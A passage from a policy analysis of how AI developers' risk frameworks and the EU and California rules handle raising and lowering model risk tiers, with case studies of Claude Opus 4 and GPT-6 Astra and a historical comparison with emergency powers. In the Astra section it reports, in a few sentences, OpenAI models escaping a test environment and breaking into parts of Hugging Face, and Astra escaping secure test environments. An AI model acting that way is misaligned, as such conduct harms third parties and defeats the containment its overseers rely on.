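The bank and platform rules rely on counts of assets and users, which provide a fresh and fairly reliable number each quarter or year. An AI regime lacks this advantage because successive tests may all share the same error. The AI Act relies on reasons instead of a run of low numbers, which is sensible when no single number measures the risk. But Article 52 only describes the kind of reasons a developer must give for a reassessment, not how strong they must be.

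## What do AI developers' frameworks say about coming down?

The AI Act gives designated models a narrow written way out of their tier. AI companies' own frameworks say much less about leaving. Anthropic's policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) all explain how a model comes to need stronger safeguards, but none sets a test score, a waiting period or a separate procedure for removing them later. A company that wants to move a model to a lower tier has to use another route, such as making the original case for that tier again, pointing to a careless rival, or rewriting the framework.

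Developers' frameworks generally seem to lack rules for lowering a tier. METR's comparison of twelve company policies lists the elements they share, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy, but not rules for lowering a tier. Because the list covers only common elements, it could omit a rule that only one or two companies had written.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
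|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a raise | No convincing case that the model is far enough below a threshold | Company judges that a model has crossed a threshold | Company finds High or Critical capability | Alert prompts a review; critical level calls for safeguards |
| Evidence for lowering | Apparently the same case as for staying low | Not stated | Not stated, apart from the rival-release clause | Not stated |
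| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and a trust if the case leans on rivals' risks | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice; board can reverse | Internal governance bodies |
| Buffer below the threshold | Yes, without a figure | Not stated | "Safety margins" in a companion document, without figures | Yes, between alert and critical level |
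| Minimum stay or expiry | None, but yearly re-approval of safeguards | None | None, but yearly review of the framework | None |
| What the company publishes | Summaries of tests and safeguards at release | Risk Report every three to six months | Test results for major releases; any cut made because of a rival | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

### Anthropic's case for staying low

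Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to do four things to keep a newly tested model at ASL-2. It had to map the likely routes to catastrophe and argue convincingly that it had missed no important one. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't draw those skills out, even from a version without safety training. It also had to forecast whether further training or better prompting would change the results before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, move it to ASL-3 and check that it didn't need ASL-4.

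The policy also allowed the company to store or release a model under ASL-2 whenever the model was far enough from the thresholds. Read literally, this covers a model already at ASL-3. The same case that would have kept a model at ASL-2 would therefore also return it there from ASL-3, so the policy was cautious but had no hysteresis.

However, it did little to make anyone check. Anthropic had to run a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Such an assessment might clear a model, but both triggers were meant to catch rising capabilities. A new study that cast doubt on an old result would not have triggered an assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order one at any time.

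Anthropic also had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year to confirm that they were still suitable. This resembles an expiry default, but the policy didn't say that the safeguards would lapse without approval.

### How binding is "equally or more robust"?

Version 3.4 no longer lists the safeguards that future models will need. Anthropic found such lists too rigid, so it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for the safety of its systems. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for safeguards that are already in place.

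Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The details may change, but the company "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". That sentence is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to a one-way rule.

The promise is about how strong the safeguards are, not which models get them. If Anthropic decided that a particular model was below the weapons threshold after all, the promise would no longer cover it, and the company could move it out of ASL-3 without weakening ASL-3 itself.

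The promise sets a clear standard only for the classifiers, which must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used for ASL-3. For the rest, including rewards for outside testers and the security controls, somebody has to judge whether a new combination is as strong as the old one. Safeguards can also weaken without any decision by the company, because attackers learn. Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

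The column containing the promise is only an overview of commitments made elsewhere, according to a footnote. The matching rule in the main text is looser. Anthropic will either keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", so it can relax a safeguard as long as it reports the change. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

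Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the company relaxed a safeguard just after one report's cut-off date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months.

Anthropic can also change the promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees aspects of the company's governance. The policy doesn't require the trust to agree. Anthropic must publish the new text and a list of changes by the day the text takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four more times by July.

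The promise is therefore much weaker than a latch that only an outsider can reset. But it makes it harder for the company to retreat quietly, because it would have to list the change publicly and defend it.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems that society relies on. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a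 Critical one also needs them during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Its members are OpenAI staff, appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group, but the board can reverse the decision. The framework doesn't name a different body for lowering a level. The only asymmetry in the procedure is that the group has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly.

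The rules of evidence are more lopsided. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores below them, the group may conclude that it lacks High capability. If it scores above them, the group can accept the result or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. A deep dive can therefore clear a model before OpenAI assigns it a level, but the framework has no corresponding step for a model that already has a level.

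That omission matters most for models placed at a level because the company could not rule it out. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU. The document confirms that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI took this approach to the Critical level in August 2026, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that raises a model's level for this reason should expect some of its doubts to prove unfounded, and would benefit from deciding in advance what would settle them.

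### Two ways down that OpenAI has closed

In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and the second rating determined whether OpenAI could release the model. Safeguards could therefore lower a model's rating. OpenAI abandoned this approach in the 2025 version, calling it "flawed" to run the capability tests again on the safeguarded model. Good safeguards now allow OpenAI to release a High model, but the model remains High, just as safeguards can't keep a model out of the AI Act's upper tier.

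OpenAI also fixed the point of comparison. A model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so it can't drop below the threshold merely because newer tools catch up with it. In version 2.2, Anthropic similarly compared its models with the online resources of 2023. A fixed date keeps marginal risk out of the threshold's definition, although both companies let it influence which safeguards they require.

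A change to the framework can still remove a whole category of risk. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, reasoning that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get. These may be good reasons, but they are about the category rather than any particular model, so no model had to pass a new test.

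OpenAI also discontinued its "low" and "medium" levels, which it said played no part in how it ran the framework. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, each of the two remaining levels corresponds to specific commitments. A model that lost its High rating would therefore have no lower level to fall to, and the framework would no longer require the High safeguards for it.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

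In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says the new version will cover safeguards in both training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do, but does not mention lowering a level.

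OpenAI does not seem to have published the revision by early December. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was still working on a framework for these practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to release.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 1 September 2026, before that update, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the existing framework. A company that can't finish its rules for entering a tier before it needs them is even less likely to have finished its rules for leaving.

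### Pauses have clearer exits than tiers

The companies do write rules for ending pauses. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would withdraw a released model it could not protect well enough, and could release it again once the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also let paused research on Astra resume as each piece of work met stricter security requirements.

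In each case, the company ends the pause by adding safeguards, so the model stays in the higher tier. A rule for this is easier to write than a rule for lowering a tier, because the company can more easily check that it has installed a control than that a model lacks an ability. The rule still has a weakness if the company itself decides which safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI's new monitoring system applies the cannot-rule-out standard on a much shorter timescale. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The announcement doesn't specify what evidence they would need to restart it.

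Companies can also relax safeguards for some users without lowering the model's tier. Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from its classifiers. Version 2.2 of its framework required it to show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. OpenAI lists identity checks and established customer relationships among the measures that could support wider access. For a biologist whose legitimate questions the classifiers block, an exemption may solve the problem without anyone having to prove the model is harmless.

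### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework contains one explicit rule for weakening safeguards. Another developer might release a High or Critical system without comparable protection. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may reduce the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, on three conditions:

- It judges that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
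- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The model's level stays the same and only its safeguards change. The argument is that strict safeguards achieve less if an attacker can use the rival's model. But the third condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of a careless competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its own to stop only 51% and still be more protective than the rival.

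The first condition therefore has to be the main limit on relaxing safeguards, but it may be easy to meet when each company considers only its own effect. If four companies relax their safeguards because a fifth has none, each may be right that it has added little risk. But if the fifth company then withdraws its model, attackers can still choose from four weakly protected models that used to be well protected.

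OpenAI's clause sets no procedure for restoring the safeguards. If the rival improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own ahead of them, because the third condition continues to apply. If the rival withdrew its model, the reason for the reduction would disappear, but the clause does not explicitly require OpenAI to reverse it or set a deadline for doing so, so the lower safeguards could become permanent.

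Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires the three conditions only for an adjustment under the clause, not for this routine judgement. A careless rival might therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without a public acknowledgement.

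A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework contained a looser clause, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It did not promise to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

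Version 3.4 makes this argument harder to use. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. This is the clearest case in the three frameworks where a more permissive argument needs approval from more people.

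Competitors' actions can also lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so.

Another commitment takes less evidence to end than to start. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. But the duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the model is just as dangerous as before.

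### Why a buffer is not a deadband

Google DeepMind gives the most explicit account of a buffer. Its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Because a model might reach such a level between two rounds of testing, the company also runs "early warning evaluations" with a lower alert threshold. The gap between this threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and plans a response.

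Suppose the critical level is 100 on some scale, the alert is at 80, and a model moves to a higher tier when it reaches the alert. Five rounds of tests give readings of 78, 83, 79, 82 and 68.

| Rule | Tier after each reading | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise at 80, lower below 80 (buffer only) | Low, high, low, high, low | 4 |
| Raise at 80, lower below 70 (buffer and deadband) | Low, high, high, high, low | 2 |

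Both rules have a buffer of 20 points, so the model is unlikely to reach 100 unnoticed. But readings can hover around 80 as easily as around 100, and only the second rule has a deadband to stop the tier from flipping back and forth.

A buffer and a deadband also need different calculations. The buffer has to cover how much a model's abilities might grow before the next test, plus any test error. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a company tests its models after every fourfold increase, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for error. The right deadband depends instead on how much an unchanged model's results vary from test to test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the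 right buffer size, a difficulty that would also affect a deadband.

A buffer makes it more important to have a way to lower a model's tier, because it deliberately includes some models that have not reached the critical level, and a few of them never will. These models need less headroom once their training has ended, but they still need some. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework included headroom because a customer might fine-tune a finished model, or a thief might steal and modify it.

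In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework. More levels can allow smaller steps, and a small step down is easier to justify than a large one. But readings can hover around the boundary of each level, so adding levels doesn't remove the need for a deadband.

### What the law requires when something changes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

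This rule applies equally to stricter and looser frameworks. It also lets a developer change its framework and justify the change up to a month later, whereas Anthropic's policy requires publication by the day an amendment takes effect. The 30-day rule doesn't cover moving one model to a lower tier under an unchanged framework, although a developer must publish some information about its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

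California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a written exit rule would bind the company more firmly than a voluntary promise. This might make exit rules more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

The EU's Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, requires more of the developers who sign it. They must record how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. They must also assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that it is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it.

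Developers also write a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable and what conditions could make that explanation fail. OpenAI says it documents such conditions. A developer must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation, for example if the model gains new tools or a serious incident occurs. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about a model has changed.

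Most of these triggers are for bad news, which is consistent with the Code not requiring developers to plan for leaving a tier. The Code does require them to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers, and a template framework from METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, has a heading for those timelines.

The Code's one allowance for low risk lets a developer do less testing on a new model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. OpenAI has a comparable rule, under which a smaller or adapted version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safeguards. These rules let developers apply an older model's good results to a new one, but they don't provide a way to move a model down from a higher tier.

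## What has happened when AI models came near a threshold?

The frameworks give little guidance on lowering a tier, so developers' past decisions are the best evidence of what they would do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved models to a higher tier because they could not rule out that the models had reached a threshold. There seems to be no public record of either company later moving any of them back down.

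### Claude Opus 4 stayed up

Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 protections before it had a model that might need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but a model released soon afterwards might. Putting Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 also let staff test and refine the protections before a model definitely needed them. Because this was useful whether or not Opus 4 was dangerous, Anthropic had a reason to keep the protections even if it later found that the model didn't need them.

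Anthropic had said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but it does not seem to have announced that conclusion for Opus 4 or any later model. In February 2026 it wrote that it had been working to improve the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them, and that the safeguards had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. In July 2026 it gave its new model, Claude Opus 5, the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

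The word "may" meant Anthropic did not have to act. The question also became less pressing as Anthropic released newer models, because customers who wanted its best model soon had no reason to use Opus 4.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be less clear than it had expected. In February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which quick biology tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and stronger models arrived before slower laboratory trials ended.

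This delay affects raising and lowering a tier differently. A trial of last year's model can't clear this year's model, which may be able to do things the old one couldn't. A late result could still justify lowering the old model's tier, because that model hasn't changed, but only the people still using it would benefit.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But it found that its own uncertainty weakened its argument.

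### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

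The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under ASL-3 about a month earlier. The models ran without safety classifiers, which is the right condition for deciding on a tier. But participants could switch freely between models, so the trial can't isolate the effect of Opus 4. The available models also changed along the way, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both joining in August. (Anthropic hasn't named the trial it supported, but it may well be this one. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum,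 an industry body to which Anthropic belongs.)

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. On cell growing alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

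After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a large one.

### Could the trial have justified a lower tier?

Four of the nine people who completed the central tasks were in the AI group. By a rough calculation, the chance of this main result is about 24% if AI made no difference, because each of the nine was then about equally likely to come from either group. The chance is under 4% if AI tripled a person's chance of success, because about three-quarters of the successes should then come from the AI group. The result is therefore about 6.5 times as probable with no effect as with a tripling. It is only about 2.5 times as probable with no effect as with a doubling.

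If the probability of danger starts at 5%, both ratios would satisfy the lenient ten-period rule described earlier, which requires about 2 to 1, but they fall far short of the 95 to 1 that the strict test requires. The starting probability also matters a lot. If Anthropic had thought Opus 4 had a 50% chance of being dangerous, evidence of 6.5 to 1 would have left a 13% chance, well above the 4.8% at which the higher tier was the better choice in the earlier example.

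The trial had little statistical power because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they observed, a trial would need roughly 540 participants to reach odds of 95 to 1 against a tripling, and about 1,300 to reach the same odds against a doubling. Easier tasks would need fewer people but would be less like making a weapon.

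Even with more participants, the study would have left some questions open. Anthropic has never said whether doubling someone's chances would count as the significant help that its threshold describes. The novices may also have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker might try much harder than a student paid by the hour. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

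The trial could have formed part of a case for lowering Opus 4's tier, together with tests by skilled people trying to get the most out of the model, but the trial alone was not enough.

### Astra: from doubt to confirmation in four weeks

OpenAI's most important case concerned hacking and developed much faster. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Weeks later, test results for Astra, a model still in development that was not involved in the incident, gave separate cause for alarm.

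| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| July | Halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Pause |
| 6–7 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Precautionary raise, pause |
| 11 August | Had split Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two levels of access | Access |
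| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in training and a continuing hold on its largest planned run | Pause |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | End of a pause |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold | Tier confirmed |
| 3 September | Released Astra with limits on cyber work | Access |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so Astra's possible Critical status was not its only cause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic did not follow, saying its guardrails already prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first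 in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI says it checked each research workload individually after the Hugging Face incident. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. OpenAI held the largest run for longer while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

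OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. The company had become more worried about what the model could do, but it was satisfied with the controls around the training. OpenAI set the requirements for those controls and decided for itself when it had met them.

OpenAI had direct evidence for Critical status. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. Successes like these are hard to dismiss, and testers can get them in days. Biology has no test this quick, which helps explain why OpenAI resolved its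 doubt in under four weeks while Anthropic's lasted for months. A waiting period that suits one kind of risk may therefore be far too short or too long for another.

### What the Critical safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI also said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a figure.

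Lowering Astra's tier would not eliminate the whole 20%. OpenAI requires the monitoring during reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of any model at least as capable as Sol, which is only at High. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every other internal use of the model with tools. Only the part of the 20% that comes from this extension clearly depends on the tier.

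The released model has a similar system, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Where OpenAI placed later models

| Models | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High |
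| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | Critical | High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September) | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | Critical | High |

OpenAI had good grounds for putting GPT-6 Sol and Luna in a lower cyber tier than Astra, because they are less capable. On the test built from recent flaws, Astra succeeded up to 31.5% of the time, Sol 5.5% and Luna never, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety. Astra also escaped from 10 of 22 secure test environments, while Sol and Luna each escaped from one.

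Their biology results were much closer to the line:

| Biology test | Mark that suggests High | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Laboratory protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| General troubleshooting | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Both models passed two tests and failed two, and OpenAI treated both as High, as it had their GPT-5.6 predecessors. The card doesn't explain how the company weighs mixed results. OpenAI may treat a pass on any one test as enough for High, or be reluctant to place a model lower than its predecessor. Either approach would keep small differences in score from changing the tier between versions.

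EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that by November the Sol line had moved up, with GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra both at Critical for cybersecurity, and that Astra had also reached High for AI self-improvement. Outside testing gives no reason to lower the Astra models' tiers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests in the hardest simulated network attack used by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

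### Where Anthropic placed later models

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to design and deploy such a weapon.

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had probably crossed CB-1, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of its system card. The summary's *Overview* says the model fell short of CB-2 because it lacked the open-ended scientific reasoning that truly novel work requires. Nobody publicly settled whether Opus 4, the weaker model with which the doubt began, had also crossed CB-1.

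Anthropic has assigned several later models to risk tiers by comparing them with stronger models. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and treated Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. For Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic relied partly on the fact that it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. These comparisons are quick, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

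In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same finding for the earlier Mythos 5.1, points out that the assessment depended heavily on tests run by people. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. If the human tests are slow, the problem Anthropic had with its lower threshold could return at the higher one.

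The threshold has also changed between decisions. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic replaced simpler definitions with more detailed ones. The "not crossed" decisions in April and November may therefore have been based on slightly different definitions.

gentic.news reports that Anthropic added protections aimed at both thresholds for Mythos 5, although it had found that the model met only the lower one. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it makes a later reversal harder to notice, because Anthropic could relax the extra protections without changing that finding.

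### Has any tier oscillated?

No model from either company seems to have been moved up a tier, then down, then up again. But this is weak evidence that the present rules prevent oscillation, because a model's tier can't oscillate if it is never lowered.

A model's risk tier also has few chances to change, because developers do most of their testing before release and then turn to the next model. The releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were only 75 days apart. If a company retested each released model every month, results near a threshold would probably start to conflict, as the results of GPT-6 Sol's four biology tests already do.

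OpenAI gave different models cyber ratings of Critical in early September, High later that month and Critical in November, so the sequence does not show one model's tier being lowered and then raised. GPT-6 Astra was still Critical when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at High. A model's rating also applies to new products that run on it. OpenAI's "dots" agents were Critical when they launched on 29 September because they run on GPT-6 Astra.

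### Changes that can look like a lower tier

Widening access is the change most easily mistaken for lowering a tier. At launch, Astra's users could do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but could not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak. In November, it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, and expanded access for trusted defenders. More people could then use dangerous abilities, but OpenAI had not decided that the abilities were less dangerous.

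Access to a model can also shrink while its risk tier stays the same. On 12 June 2026, users lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The directive caused the loss of access, rather than a new assessment of the models' capabilities.

Safeguards can weaken by accident. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external classifiers off. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders, while earlier models tested the same way had refused more often. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the next version refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The biology tier was High before and after, so the tier alone would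 not have revealed the problem.

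## Do raised safeguards get stuck, and have any been relaxed safely?

No AI company seems to have lowered a tier, but this may not mean much because companies have had tiers for only a few years. Governments have a longer record with emergency measures. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that such measures work like a ratchet, in that they are easier to introduce than to reverse.

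### The ratchet thesis

Higgs divides a crisis into five stages: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality (quoted in Lanke, 2014). Government shrinks during retrenchment but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs's thesis therefore allows some measures to end, as long as others remain.

According to *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009), some emergency agencies stay open after a crisis, some emergency laws stay in force, some court rulings become precedents for normal times, and the public gets used to a more active government. Higgs gives a large role to opportunists inside and outside the state. Agencies and firms that get money from a measure have a strong reason to defend it, while the people who would gain from ending it may each have little at stake. Fear of blame for ending a measure too early also helps keep measures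 in place, and it probably helped to keep American threat levels up.

The main criticism is that most crises seem to have little lasting effect on public spending. A reader in a 2014 Econlib discussion, who largely agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, described crises as temporary shocks, with the Great Depression as the exception. US federal spending fell from more than 40% of the economy during the Second World War to about 11% in 1948, close to its level in 1940. Higgs replies in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (Independent Institute) that the important legacies are institutional and ideological, so they don't show up in spending data. He may be right, but this makes the thesis hard to test, because one can nearly always find some attitude that a crisis changed. The thesis is easier to test on individual measures that have start and end dates.

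### Emergencies that lapse unless the president renews them

A declaration of national emergency gives an American president extra powers, such as freezing foreigners' assets. Little recounts that in the 1970s a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. A 1977 House report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief".

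They have been neither. Presidents had declared 91 under the Act by 24 June 2026, according to Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The status notes in that list give this count:

| What happened to the emergency | Number |
|---|---|
| In force, either renewed or less than a year old | 47 |
| Ended by a president or by Congress | 33 |
| Apparently lapsed because nobody renewed it | 5 |
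| Neither a renewal nor an ending recorded | 6 |

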